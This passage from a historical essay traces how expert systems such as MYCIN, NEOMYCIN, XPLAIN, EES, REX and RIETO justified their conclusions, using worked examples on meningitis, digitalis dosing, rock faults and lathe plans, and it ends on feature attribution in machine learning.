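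The general account loses detail. The list doesn't explain why *E. coli* gets 0.75 and the other two bacteria 0.5. Clancey's most complicated example shows the same loss more plainly. Rule 500 is a table that divides the amount of protein in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives, for each range, separate certainty factors for and against bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. An expert summarized it in one sentence, saying that below 40 he thought of a virus, and above 100 of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. When asked to go further, he said that a low value suggested an acute process and a high one a severe or long-term process, and finally that an infection of the meninges stimulates the production of protein. This last principle explains the whole table, but nobody could use it to tell one type of meningitis from another, so a student needs both the principle and the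 table.

To show that a program could produce explanations at this level, Clancey wrote one that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the typical course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program first removed the conditions that only screened out pointless questions or set the context. This left a single condition to explain in the great majority of rules. For the rule linking alcoholism with the bacterium *Diplococcus*, it printed two reasons: alcoholics may breathe in secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and they are compromised hosts. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* lives in everyone's throat and that the blood carries it from the lungs to the brain. Clancey presents the program as a demonstration and does not report trying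 it on students.

### Doubts about the demand for reasons

Experts cannot always give a system's builder the justifications for their rules. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not say why the rules were correct. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. The tetracycline chain may therefore justify the rule well without accurately describing how any physician thinks.

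When a rule rests on an empirical association, no one can give the builder a causal explanation for it. The builder should admit this and cite whatever studies found the correlation. Clancey counts statistical studies as support knowledge, so such a rule can still be justified. The justification will show that the rule tends to hold, but it won't help much in recognizing a patient for whom the rule fails.

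A justification can be useful even if it is false. For years medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis rather than the viral or fungal kind. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but the rule still works and the explanation still helps students recall it. It can mislead them, though, if they use it for anything else. A student might expect the glucose level to track the number of bacteria, or might dismiss the diagnosis when it does not, and the rule gives no grounds for doing either.

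Causal steps can make rules easier to understand, but Clancey decided that putting them into the rules for the program to reason through would often work badly. A physician can rarely observe how an organism got into the body, and tends to infer the route after making the diagnosis. Physicians turn to causes mainly when a finding is odd or when they want to check that a finished diagnosis fits. If a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth turns up in the heart, for instance, they ask about recent dental work. In meningitis, physicians usually have to manage a wide range of possibilities quickly, and weak associations between findings and diseases are better for this than a single causal path.

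He concluded that support knowledge has to be kept alongside the rules and partly duplicate them. A justification drawn from it would therefore be post hoc, and someone would have to keep it consistent with the rules.

### What a justification is for

The best reason to accept this extra work is that a person who knows why a rule holds can tell when to break it. Suppose a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the drug most likely to cure it. MYCIN's rule forbids the drug. A physician who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth can weigh blackened teeth against the risk of death and prescribe it anyway. MYCIN could not make that comparison because its rule recorded the prohibition but not the harm it was meant to prevent.

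Clancey also describes a real outbreak that MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed. *Coccidioides*, a fungus of California's San Joaquin Valley, can cause meningitis, and people normally caught it by going there. Several years before he wrote, cases began to appear in the San Francisco Bay Area. Newspapers reported that freak south-easterly winds had carried the fungus there. Patients were still catching the disease through contact with the fungus, but they had not needed to travel.

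Clancey and Letsinger print a consultation that shows how a program could go wrong in such a case. NEOMYCIN, the successor to MYCIN that they built, asks whether the patient has ever been to an area where the fungus is common. The user answers no, both of the program's rules linking such travel to the fungus fail, and the consultation moves on. A Bay Area patient would also have truthfully answered no. Someone who understood that travel matters only because it brings people into contact with the fungus could have looked for other ways the patient might have been exposed. A physician could not have learned about the winds from this justification, but would have known from it that news about them was relevant.

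Reasons also help people revise a set of rules. A physician new to MYCIN who wanted to change the protein table would first have to find out the reasons for its numbers. Without a record of those reasons, the meaning of a rule can drift. In MYCIN the term "significant" came to cover both evidence of an infection and cultures free of contamination, because rule authors skipped an intermediate step and wrote rules that concluded directly that a disease was significant. Clancey called this concept broadening. It did not make the program's advice worse, but vague rules are hard to understand and change. In 1983 he thought a more principled way of writing rules would prevent it. Ten years later he believed that it happens in every set of rules that people keep extending, and that a useful justification should record what was wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it.

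Justifying a rule helps students remember it and make sense of new rules, although a student who derived every diagnosis from first principles would be slow. Clancey later became less respectful of the rules. In 1993 he wrote that if he could start again, he would give students MYCIN itself and challenge them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why.

### How NEOMYCIN stored its strategy

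Clancey and Letsinger built NEOMYCIN to separate the medical facts in MYCIN's rules from the procedure for using them. The facts include a taxonomy of diseases, causal links and the associations between findings and diagnoses. The procedure consists of tasks, which are diagnostic goals such as testing a hypothesis, and metarules, which are methods for carrying out the tasks. Each metarule has a condition, which depends on the differential, the recent findings and the medical knowledge, and an action, which is to ask a question, apply a medical rule or start another task. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version of NEOMYCIN with 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which referred to medicine.

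Davis had already added metarules to MYCIN, but his were full of medical detail. For a pelvic abscess, one metarule had the program try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. It did not include the principle behind this order, which is to consider common causes first. A builder would have had to write a similar metarule for each infection, and a student who read them all might still miss the principle. NEOMYCIN's metarules contain the principle, and the program uses its taxonomy to look up which causes are common.

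In one consultation, NEOMYCIN is given the case of a four-year-old boy with double vision, headache and a stiff neck. After a few questions, the possible diagnoses include chronic meningitis and a brain abscess. Both are long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but only the abscess is confined to one place in the brain. Under one metarule, when two diagnoses differ in some feature of the disease process, the program should ask a question that separates them. NEOMYCIN therefore asks whether the boy has focal neurological signs, which would point to damage in one place.

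Later in the same case, the system tests whether the boy has leukaemia and begins by asking whether he is a compromised host. MYCIN asked the same thing in question 23 of its consultation. It answered three WHYs about that question with three rules, and the user could only guess at the policy behind them. The policy, as Hasling and colleagues state it, is to ask a general question before a specific one when possible.

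NEOMYCIN can produce such an answer because it records each task it starts and each metarule that succeeds. When a user types WHY, the program finds the task that led to the question and the metarule that called for that task. It prints the task's purpose and then the condition that made the metarule apply, with the patient's details filled in. If the user asks why the severity of a headache matters, the program replies that it is trying to characterize the finding it has just received, and that severity is a characterizing feature of headache. The command ABSTRACT gives the same answer as a general principle about recent findings, without mentioning headache. Two consultations about a patient called Mary show how far this differs from MYCIN's method.

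| | MYCIN | NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the user | Does Mary live in a crowded environment? | Has Mary been hospitalized recently? |
| Purpose given after WHY | To find which organisms might be causing the infection | To round out the diagnostic information by looking into her medical history |
| Reason given for the question | She has bacterial meningitis and no organisms were visible on the stain, so crowding would be weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis* | Some general questions that could help with the diagnosis remain unasked |
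| Missing strategy | Why it asks about crowding at this point | None at this level |
| Missing support | Why crowding points to *Neisseria* | What a stay in hospital could have to do with her illness |

Only NEOMYCIN's answer shows Mary's physician what stage the consultation has reached. MYCIN's answer is more useful to a physician who wants to know what will follow from a "yes". Neither contains a medical justification, such as the fact that disease spreads readily where people live close together. Hasling and colleagues found in trials that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate a strategic explanation, but they do not report the number of participants or the test method.

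The strategic answers have a clear advantage over a causal story stored beside the rules, which is that they are faithful, because they are drawn from the metarules that actually run the consultation. The exceptions were decisions the builders had left in ordinary program code. NEOMYCIN could not explain these properly until the builders rewrote two such functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules.

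Storing a strategy also doesn't show that it is a good one. In 1983 NEOMYCIN could not explain why it tried its metarules in a particular order or what justified them, and Clancey admitted that some of the ordering was arbitrary because he had no theory to base it on. A user could therefore ask what justified a metarule, just as Clancey had asked what justified the tetracycline rule.

The missing medical reasons for the rules remained the larger gap. Clancey and Letsinger had planned to record justifications for NEOMYCIN's rules, but when Clancey compared six programs in 1983, including NEOMYCIN, he found that none represented the support for its own rules. Swartout's XPLAIN instead recorded the reasons for a program while writing it.

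## Recording the reasons while the program is built

The old Digitalis Therapy Advisor lowered the dose for high calcium because high calcium can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way as digitalis. The code left this reason out because the program did not need it to calculate a dose. In Swartout's view, expert systems were typically built this way, by a programmer who reasoned from the facts of a field to a procedure and then wrote down only the procedure. Better wording in the explanations could not solve the problem, because the reasons had never been in the program.

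Swartout's solution was to have a computer do the programmer's reasoning too. XPLAIN uses general knowledge about drugs and the heart to write the code of a new Digitalis Advisor, and records each step as it goes. When a physician questions the Advisor, the answer comes from this record. Automatic programming, in which one program writes another, was already an active research field, but Swartout noted in 1981 that using it to produce explanations was new.

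### The five parts of XPLAIN

- The domain model holds the facts of the field, such as which conditions cause which.
- The domain principles are general methods, such as what to do before giving a drug to someone who may be sensitive to it.
- The Writer is the automatic programmer, which applies the principles to the facts and produces code.
- The refinement structure is the design record that the Writer leaves behind. It shows how each piece of code follows from the principles and the facts.
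- The English generator turns parts of that record into answers.

Swartout compares XPLAIN's facts and procedures to the two halves of medical school, where students spend two years learning facts in class and two more learning procedures by watching experienced physicians. Like NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart, so a builder can change or reuse either one. For example, most of the principles about sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a different domain model. The facts about what digitalis does to the heart help both to prevent and to detect poisoning.

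The refinement structure is a tree with a very general goal, "administer digitalis", at the top. The Writer breaks this goal into more specific ones, such as anticipating toxicity, until it reaches operations built into the system, such as multiplying two numbers or setting a variable. The operations at the bottom of the tree make up the finished Advisor. The Writer builds the tree once, before any consultation, and Swartout points out that the program does not change while a physician is using it.

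### From a principle to working code

Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the dose that helps is close to the dose that poisons. Too much of it increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. When several parts set the pace at once, the heart may go into ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of its rhythm. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood increase automaticity too. A simplified version of the domain model stores these facts as causal links:

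- Increased digitalis → increased automaticity
- Low potassium → increased automaticity
- High calcium → increased automaticity
- Increased automaticity → ventricular fibrillation

The advice to the physician comes from a principle, not from any of these links. The principle, which Swartout describes as common sense, is to give less of a drug if something in the patient makes the drug's harmful effects worse. It has three parts.

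| Part | Its job | In this principle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tells the Writer what the principle can achieve | Anticipate the toxicity of a *drug* |
| Domain rationale | Gives a pattern to look for in the domain model | A *finding* causes a *dangerous change*, and an increased level of the *drug* causes the same change |
| Prototype method | Gives the general procedure | If the *finding* is present, reduce the dose of the *drug*; if not, keep the dose as it is |

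The words in italics are variables. When the Writer comes to the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity, it looks for a principle with a matching goal and sets *drug* to digitalis. If several principles match, it uses the most specific one.

The Writer then searches the domain model for the pattern in the domain rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both match because, like digitalis, they increase automaticity, which leads to ventricular fibrillation. Digitalis also slows the conduction of impulses through the heart, which can make the heart beat too slowly, but the simplified model links neither potassium nor calcium to that effect. The Writer applies three more tests to each match. The finding must not be the raised level of digitalis itself, it counts only once even if it causes several dangerous changes, and its effect must at least add to that of the drug.

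For each match, the Writer copies the prototype method and fills in the variables. This produces one piece of program that reduces the dose of digitalis if potassium is low, and another that reduces it if calcium is high. The Writer places both in the refinement structure under "anticipate toxicity", where they become new goals. It still has to work out, for example, how to test for low potassium and how to reduce a dose.

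The Writer must also settle whether a patient with both problems needs one dose reduction or two. It treats this as another goal and finds a principle that runs the checks one after the other, passing the adjusted dose from the first to the second. The principle applies only if three conditions hold. Neither finding can cause the other, because the program would then reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. Having both must be worse than having one. Each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative.

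In simplified form, the finished code does this:

1. If potassium is low, multiply the dose by the constant for low potassium. Otherwise leave the dose alone.
2. Take the dose from step 1. If calcium is above 11, multiply the dose by 0.8. Otherwise leave it alone.

In one sample case the potassium was normal and the calcium was 13, so the Advisor reduced a dose of 0.25 to 0.20. (The full version also checks for damage to the heart muscle, which this patient did not have.) The code tests and multiplies numbers, and automaticity appears nowhere in it.

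### Assembling the answer to "why?"

When the new Advisor prompts for the patient's potassium level, the physician can type "why?". XPLAIN finds the Advisor's current step in the refinement structure and builds an answer from the parts of the structure around it.

| Where the words come from | What the physician learns |
|---|---|
| The goal above the step | The Advisor is trying to anticipate digitalis toxicity |
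| The domain rationale, with the matched facts filled in | Low potassium increases automaticity, which may bring on ventricular fibrillation, and more digitalis also increases automaticity |
| The prototype method, filled in the same way | The Advisor therefore lowers the dose if it finds low potassium |

When asked a similar question about calcium, the old Advisor only listed its current goals. The new answer gives the backing for the step, in Toulmin's sense. Unlike MYCIN's tetracycline rule, it also names the harm that the lower dose should prevent.

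Clancey had expected builders to store such reasons alongside the rules and keep the two consistent by hand. XPLAIN avoids that work because its justifications use the same facts from which the Writer produced the code. If a builder corrects a causal link and runs the Writer again, the program and its justifications change together. The answer is therefore a faithful account of how the step came to be in the program, but not of the consultation itself, in which the Advisor only compares a number with a threshold and does not reason about automaticity.

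The record also made it possible to leave bookkeeping steps out of explanations. These steps had cluttered the old Advisor's account of a patient's thyroid function. Builders can mark a step in a prototype method as being of interest only to programmers, and the generator then leaves all the code that the Writer makes from that step out of its answers to physicians. If the Advisor asks about paroxysmal atrial tachycardia with block, an abnormal heart rhythm, and a physician types "why?", the generator answers that digitalis may cause this rhythm and that it is a highly specific sign of toxicity. With the filter off, a programmer would read that the program sets a value to 1 if the sign is present and to 0 if it is absent.

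XPLAIN can also explain a principle without going through the code. The old Advisor described its method for checking sensitivities as seven steps, six of them naming a factor to check, and never explained what made something a sensitivity. XPLAIN uses the domain rationale to define a sensitivity in one sentence, as a finding that causes a dangerous change that digitalis also causes, and then lists the findings that qualify. Swartout credits the refinement structure with most of the improvement, since the routines that produced the English were not much more advanced than before.

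### An error in the old program

Building the domain model exposed a mistake in the old Advisor, which had classed myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, as a sensitivity like high calcium. The new system required the effects of sensitivities to add together, and when Swartout tried to include myxedema, it did not meet this requirement. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not make the patient more sensitive to it. The program should have accounted for myxedema by changing the excretion rate in its model of how the body handles the drug.

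A physician could have read the old Advisor's account of its thyroid check without noticing that the step was in the wrong place. The builder noticed the error when he or she had to state a reason for the step, before any user had read a justification. The case is therefore better evidence that writing down reasons improves a program than that reading them helps a physician.

### Explainable Expert Systems

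Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he and his colleagues built a framework called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). According to *Explanations in knowledge systems*, by Swartout, Paris and Moore, EES was part of the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the US military's research agency. By then the goal was to make expert systems easier to maintain as well as to explain. *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (Neches, Swartout and Moore, 1985) argued that both were hard because nobody had recorded the knowledge and reasoning behind the systems' design.

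In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, Paris describes how the framework produces advice and records where that advice came from. General methods are written as plans. Each plan has a capability description, which states what the plan can achieve, and a method, which lists the steps. A domain model again holds the facts, and a program writer turns general plans into specific actions in two ways.

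Specialization fills in a variable in a general plan. A plan for diagnosing a faulty component applies to a faulty DECserver, a piece of network equipment, because the domain model classifies a DECserver as a component. The program writer replaces "component" with "DECserver" throughout the plan's method and records the replacement.

Reformulation is for goals that no plan matches. The writer uses the domain model to turn such a goal into an equivalent goal, or set of goals, for which it may have a plan. It can do so in several ways, including these:

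- A covering reformulation splits a goal into smaller goals that together cover it.
- A redescription reformulation states the goal in other terms, using a definition in the domain model.
- An individualization reformulation turns a goal about a set of things into a separate goal for each member of the set.

XPLAIN connected principles to facts through the pattern in each principle's domain rationale. EES makes most of these connections through reformulation, so the program writer can use any definition in the domain model, including ones that a plan's author did not have in mind.

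### Why replace setq with setf?

Paris illustrates this with the Program Enhancement Advisor, a prototype that suggests improvements to programs written in Common Lisp. The user supplies a program and chooses whether to make it more readable or easier to maintain. The system can, for example, advise replacing the function setq with setf. Both store a value, but setq works only on simple variables (those named by a symbol), while setf can also store a value in other places, such as one part of a list.

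A conventional expert system would have contained the rule "replace setq with setf" and nothing more. In EES the writer derives the advice:

1. The goal is to improve maintainability. The writer has a plan for improving any characteristic of a program, and maintainability is a characteristic. By specialization, the new goal is to apply the transformations that improve maintainability.
2. No plan matches. The domain model records that every transformation is either local, meaning that one expression is enough to show whether it applies, or distributed over several places in the program. A covering reformulation splits the goal into these two cases.
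3. No plan matches the goal for local transformations either. The domain model defines a transformation that improves maintainability as one that replaces a construct with a more general one. The writer redescribes its goal in those terms.
4. The goal now concerns a set of transformations, so the writer makes a separate goal for each member. One of them is to apply the change from setq to setf.
5. The writer has a plan for this. The program goes through the user's expressions one at a time and makes the replacement wherever setq appears.

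The writer records each step in a tree called the design history, together with the kind of reformulation and the facts it used. A user who asks why the change is a good idea learns first that it improves maintainability. If the user asks "why?" again, the Advisor goes to the definition used in the third step and replies that setf is the more general of the two. (EES also worked out which of several possible questions a second "why?" was asking.)

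The quality of this justification depends on the definition. In the domain model, a change makes a program easier to maintain if it makes the program more general, which is an opinion about programming. Paris acknowledges in a footnote that some readers and users may disagree with the example, and argues that seeing the rationale is critical when they do. A programmer might hold that setq is clearer, because anyone reading it knows that only a simple variable can change. Given only the rule, this programmer couldn't tell why the Advisor recommended the change. The justification shows that the advice rests on generality alone, so a programmer who cares more about clarity has grounds to reject it.

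The Advisor would give the same justification for this advice for any program, because it does not try to determine what the user's program does. It can show why the change is good in general, but not that it is worth making in this program.

### Using justifications to find faulty knowledge

A record of reasons can also help a system find its own mistakes. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985), in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, used such a record with the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system that infers the shape of underground rock from the tilt of the layers along a borehole. Swartout had written justifications for people to read, but Smith and colleagues wanted the system itself to use them to work out which of its beliefs had caused a wrong answer.

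One example is a rule for recognizing a late fault, a break that formed after the surrounding rock had compacted. The rule classifies a fault as late if the data show a certain pattern of tilt just above it and the pattern is less than 50 feet long. The reason is that compacted rock does not bend much, so a late fault distorts only a thin layer.

The figure of 50 feet is itself derived from other beliefs. In the Gulf Coast region, the distorted layer of a late fault is less than 13 feet thick and its angle is less than 75 degrees. A borehole crosses the layer at a slant, so the length inside the layer is the thickness divided by the cosine of the angle, which is at most about 50 feet. The justification structure stores each of these beliefs, the links between them, and a label for each that marks it as a definition, a piece of theory, a statistical finding or a default assumption. It also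 records how an error in one belief would affect the beliefs that depend on it.

Suppose a geologist tells the system that it should have classified a fault as late. The system had found the right pattern in the right place, but the pattern was longer than 50 feet. A part of the system called the Critic then works back through the justification:

1. The rule missed a case it should have caught, so its limit on length may be too strict.
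2. The limit assumes that no part of the pattern is missing because the borehole has caved in, the tool has failed or the layers have not survived. A mistake here would make the pattern shorter than expected, and this one is too long. The Critic drops these suspects.
3. It also passes over beliefs that are true by definition, and puts off questioning the geological theory unless nothing else can explain the error.
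4. Two suspects remain. Either the layer is thicker than 13 feet or its angle is greater than 75 degrees.

The next step is to look for the actual thickness and angle in the data from this well. It may be best to leave the rule alone if the fault is a rare exception, but the limit should go up if the assumption fails often. Smith and colleagues planned an editor that would show the Critic's analysis to the user, who would consider how to repair the rule.

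This goes further than Davis's TEIRESIAS, where the expert had to explain why a rule had failed. An expert could use the trace to find the rule about late faults, but could find the 13 feet and the 75 degrees only through the justification. The justification also helps human readers, since a geologist working far from the Gulf Coast would see at once that both numbers come from the Gulf Coast.

Smith and colleagues left the Gulf Coast condition out of the rule because it rarely fails and does little damage when it does. In the justification, the step that drops the condition is labeled a definition. The Critic can find a faulty belief only where the builders allowed for one, and it never checks definitions, so it would miss this omission. If the rule failed at a well in another region, the Critic would attribute the failure to the thickness or the angle.

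### The cost of supplying the reasons

Swartout at first thought that automatic programming was too hard, which is the obvious objection to XPLAIN, and he planned to write the refinement structure by hand. He changed his mind as he worked. Explaining a program from an understanding of it requires a good representation of the facts and methods behind it, and once he had that, having a computer write the program was not much harder. He suspected that this was true in general and argued that, if so, nobody was likely to find an easier way to produce such explanations.

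Swartout's first account, in 1981, was more cautious. He said that automatic programming still had difficult problems besides representing knowledge, and that his conjecture had not been finally settled. XPLAIN had avoided some of these problems. It did not choose between different ways of writing the same step, recover from dead ends or make its code efficient. His reply is convincing for a program the size of the Digitalis Advisor, but his experience could not show that the method would work for a much larger one.

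One alternative was to work backwards from a finished program to its reasons, which would have allowed explanations of programs whose builders had given no thought to explanation. Swartout pointed out that this analysis would need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN did, and that the same piece of code might fit several reasons. Builders could save effort by writing part of a program by hand and leaving the rest to the Writer. XPLAIN could translate the handwritten part into English but could not give reasons for it.

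Someone therefore had to build the domain model, which took considerable work. Smith and colleagues wrote the justification for the late-fault rule by hand, and it contains some 65 supporting beliefs. At that rate, MYCIN's 450 or so rules would need about 29,000 supporting beliefs. The true number would be lower because many rules share the same reasons, and Smith and colleagues warn that what counts as a single belief is partly a matter of choice. They still worried that the work could seriously burden the specialists who supply the knowledge. They had built a prototype that generated rules and justifications together from an approximate theory of the field, much as XPLAIN did, but they did not yet know how well this would work where the theory was weak, as in geology.

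The finished systems were small. XPLAIN rewrote the parts of the old Advisor that anticipated toxicity and checked for signs of it. It did not yet judge whether digitalis was helping the patient, adjust the dose in response, or model how the body removes the drug. Swartout expected no major conceptual difficulty in adding these functions. Paris describes three demonstration-size EES systems: the Program Enhancement Advisor, a prototype for diagnosing faults in computer networks, and another for assisting cardiologists in intensive care.

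### What the record could not justify

Even with a full record, XPLAIN could not explain the built-in operations at the bottom of the tree, which had no reasons attached. Swartout considered this harmless because few physicians would ask about an operation as basic as multiplication.

A more serious gap is that XPLAIN cannot justify its numbers. The causal links in the domain model carry no weights, and the developer has to supply any constant the Writer needs. The justification about calcium therefore explains why the dose should be reduced, but not why it should be reduced by a fifth. The new Advisor uses 11 and 0.8 where the old one used 10 and 0.75, and nothing in the causal links favours one pair over the other. The same is true of the score for signs of toxicity, in which highly specific signs have a weight of 4, moderately specific signs 2 and non-specific signs 1. XPLAIN can print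 this formula clearly, but a physician who thinks that 4 is too high will find no argument for it.

XPLAIN also could not explain the conditions that had to hold before the Writer used a principle. Swartout had left them out because he thought they would interest only programmers, but he later decided this was partly wrong. A physician may well ask why a patient with low potassium and high calcium gets two reductions. The medical reason is that the two problems together are worse than either alone. The domain model contained this reason, but the generator could not include it in an explanation.

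The system also could not tell a user how much a recommendation mattered. Swartout imagines the Advisor recommending at 11 p.m. that the patient receive no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg. A nurse who followed this exactly would wake the patient at two in the morning. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference, and giving the drug earlier would be more sensible. A justification of the dose does not help the nurse decide when to give it.

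All of these justifications come from what the builders believed. The method guarantees that the program and its reasons agree, but both can be wrong. If Swartout had given the domain model a false link from myxedema to increased automaticity, the Writer would have produced a reduction for it, and XPLAIN would have justified that reduction as clearly as it justified the one for potassium.

A record of past results might have exposed such a mistake, but neither XPLAIN nor EES kept one. The answer about potassium gives a physician a good reason to lower the dose, but no figures on how patients fared when the Advisor lowered it. Smith and colleagues came closest, with beliefs that rested on statistics and a place to store how strongly the evidence supported each one, but they had not yet explored how to use it. Swartout supports his claim that XPLAIN's explanations are superior by printing them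 beside the old ones. The improvement is easy to see, but he did not test whether physicians who read the new explanations made better dosing decisions.

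## Justifications composed apart from the decision, from REX to language models

XPLAIN could justify a step because a computer had derived that step from stored reasons. Most expert systems had no record of such a derivation, and their builders would have had to rebuild them from scratch to get one. The alternative was to leave the system unchanged and have a second program compose a post hoc justification for its conclusion.

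Wick and Thompson (1992) argued for this approach in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*. Like Gilbert, they thought a trace suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. In *Explanation as a primary task in problem solving*, Wick called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thought the information in them suited an engineer best.

### How REX composes an explanation

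Wick and Thompson built a prototype called REX, short for Reconstructive Explainer. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe how it works:

1. The expert system solves the problem in its own way and passes on a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects the clues that the explanation should account for, given the restrictions of the problem.
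3. The explainer searches its own store of knowledge for concepts that connect and justify those clues.
4. A text generator puts the result into English.

REX adds the store of knowledge used in the third step. According to Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, this store holds rules, mainly causal ones, and facts about the field, and is completely separate from the expert system's own knowledge. REX searches it for a path from the case data to the conclusion the expert system has already reached. Wick calls this path the line of explanation, to distinguish it from the expert system's line of reasoning.

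The car maintenance program shows how the two lines can differ. It reached its diagnosis through a rule about coughing engines. An explainer like REX might receive only the coughing and the clogged filter as clues, and supply the causal story about petrol from its own knowledge. If the driver had also reported that the car lost power on hills, the explainer could cite this as further evidence, since an engine needs more petrol on a climb. The program had no rule about hills, so it did not use that symptom in its diagnosis.

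A builder can choose how closely the explanation follows the original reasoning. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, note that REX allows different degrees of coupling between the trace and the explanation, to suit different audiences. An engineer looking for an error needs tight coupling, because an explanation that leaves out the faulty rule won't help fix it. A driver may do better with loose coupling, which lets the explainer leave out the order of the search and mention the hills.

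Although REX is only loosely coupled to the expert system, it still has to justify the system's conclusion. If the expert system diagnoses a clogged filter when the filter is clean and the fuel pump has failed, REX will still look for a path to the filter. It will probably find one, because a clogged filter would have produced the same splutter. Only a failure to find any path would warn the driver that the diagnosis was wrong.

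### The case for reconstructing reasons

The main argument for this method is that human experts do the same. Wick points out that experts cannot remember many details of how they solved a problem. When someone asks, they combine the fragments they remember with other knowledge, such as what they learned from textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. This account fits Clancey's experience with physicians, who were slow and tentative in giving reasons for rules they followed every day.

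People can also be wrong about what influenced them when they reconstruct their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. The comparison with human experts therefore supports the claim that reconstructed explanations can be clear and informative, but not that they are faithful.

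Reconstruction also lets builders give a system whatever method solves the problem best, even one that users would not understand, because the explainer can substitute a simpler line of argument. Wick adds that explaining can improve the reasoning itself. People who describe a problem to a colleague often notice something they had missed, and a system trying to justify rules it had learned from experience might discover exceptions to them in the same way. He also proposes that a system should become more confident in a hypothesis that several methods support, though this would be sensible only if the methods did not share the same mistakes.

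These arguments quickly won support. Wick recalls heated discussions at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explanation was a problem in its own right. By the 1993 workshop, most participants agreed that it was.

### Does a reconstructed argument deceive the user?

Kühn and Birk took the idea further with RIETO, a tool that does not use the trace. It explains plans for shaping metal on a lathe, a machine that rotates a workpiece against a cutting tool. A plan gives the sequence of cuts and sets the tool, speed and feed for each. RIETO needs only the description of the workpiece, the finished plan and a store of knowledge from textbooks, past cases and experts, so it can explain a person's plan as readily as a computer's.

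Suppose the user asks why a cut has a certain speed. RIETO looks for a rule or recommendation that passes four tests:

- Its conclusion is about cutting speed, even if it recommends a different value.
- Its conditions hold for this workpiece.
- Its whole conclusion agrees with the plan. A recommendation that limits both speed and feed does not count as support if the plan respects only the limit on speed.
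- It is the most specific of those that remain.

If nothing passes the third test, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the speed and lists the recommendations for other values. RIETO is therefore more critical than REX, which only looks for a path to the conclusion it receives.

Kühn and Birk ask whether their method deceives the user, since the knowledge on the screen may have played no part in making the plan. They accept the objection for developers, who need the trace to check that the system uses its knowledge properly, but they argue that users mainly want to know whether the plan is good. They compare three plans: the one that works best in practice, the one the system proposed, and the one with the strongest arguments behind it. They argue that how far the second and third are from the first matters much more to the user than how far they are from each other. They expect RIETO's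 arguments to be better than the planner's reasoning, because RIETO can concentrate on one detail and use knowledge that the planner had to ignore in order to finish.

This is a good reply for a user deciding about a single plan. A driver who checks whether petrol is getting through learns just as much even if the program used a different reason. The reply is weaker for a user deciding how far to trust the next plan. Kühn and Birk themselves worry that nothing guarantees the system will apply the displayed knowledge to similar problems in future. If a plan's speed was right only by luck, a sound argument for that speed will make the planner look more reliable than it is.

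The third test also favours the plan, as they acknowledge. If one recommendation supports a cutting speed of 500 and an equally applicable one supports 700, a user who asks "Why?" about 500 sees only the argument for 500. To see the argument for 700, the user must ask "Why not 700?", which produces the arguments on both sides, or ask for all of RIETO's information about cutting speed in this case. RIETO and the planner also draw on the same store of knowledge, so an error copied from a textbook can appear in both the plan and its justification.

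Barzilay and colleagues object to REX on practical grounds. To find a causal path, the explainer must repeat much of the expert system's reasoning, so someone has to build and maintain that reasoning twice. They also found that developers of expert systems were slow to adopt frameworks like EES, which required extra knowledge for explanation. In their Security Assistant, which recommends ways to protect computer systems, a separate engineer designs a simplified model of the field for explanations. The expert system fills in this model while it reasons.

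One of its explanations recommends security measures at a site called Ramstein. The measures prevent illegal local login, which could enable illegal access. Illegal access could let someone modify a data file directly and so substitute false data. Each link comes from the actual run, so the explanation is closer to the program's reasoning than one composed afterwards, but it is still simplified. In the program, the relation between a defence and the damage it prevents has five parts, including locations and whatever would defeat the defence. The explanation keeps only two, so a reader does not learn what might defeat the measures.

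### When nobody wrote the rules

In machine learning, a program adjusts many numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. An explainer therefore has no expert's rule to print and no derivation of the program from principles to draw on. A developer can still measure which parts of the input affected an output. Feature attribution does this by assigning each feature of a case, such as a patient's age, a share of the result.

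Suppose a model estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death. It starts at 10% for a 50-year-old with normal blood pressure and no asthma, then adds or subtracts percentage points for each way the patient differs. This patient is 80 and has low blood pressure and asthma.

| Feature | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 |
| Age 80 | 0.3 × (80 − 50) = +9 |
| Low blood pressure | +4 |
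| Asthma | −5 |
| **Estimated risk** | **18%** |

The attribution is perfectly faithful, because this model only adds these numbers. It shows that asthma lowered the estimate by five points, but does not explain why asthma would make pneumonia less dangerous, which is the opposite of what a physician would expect.

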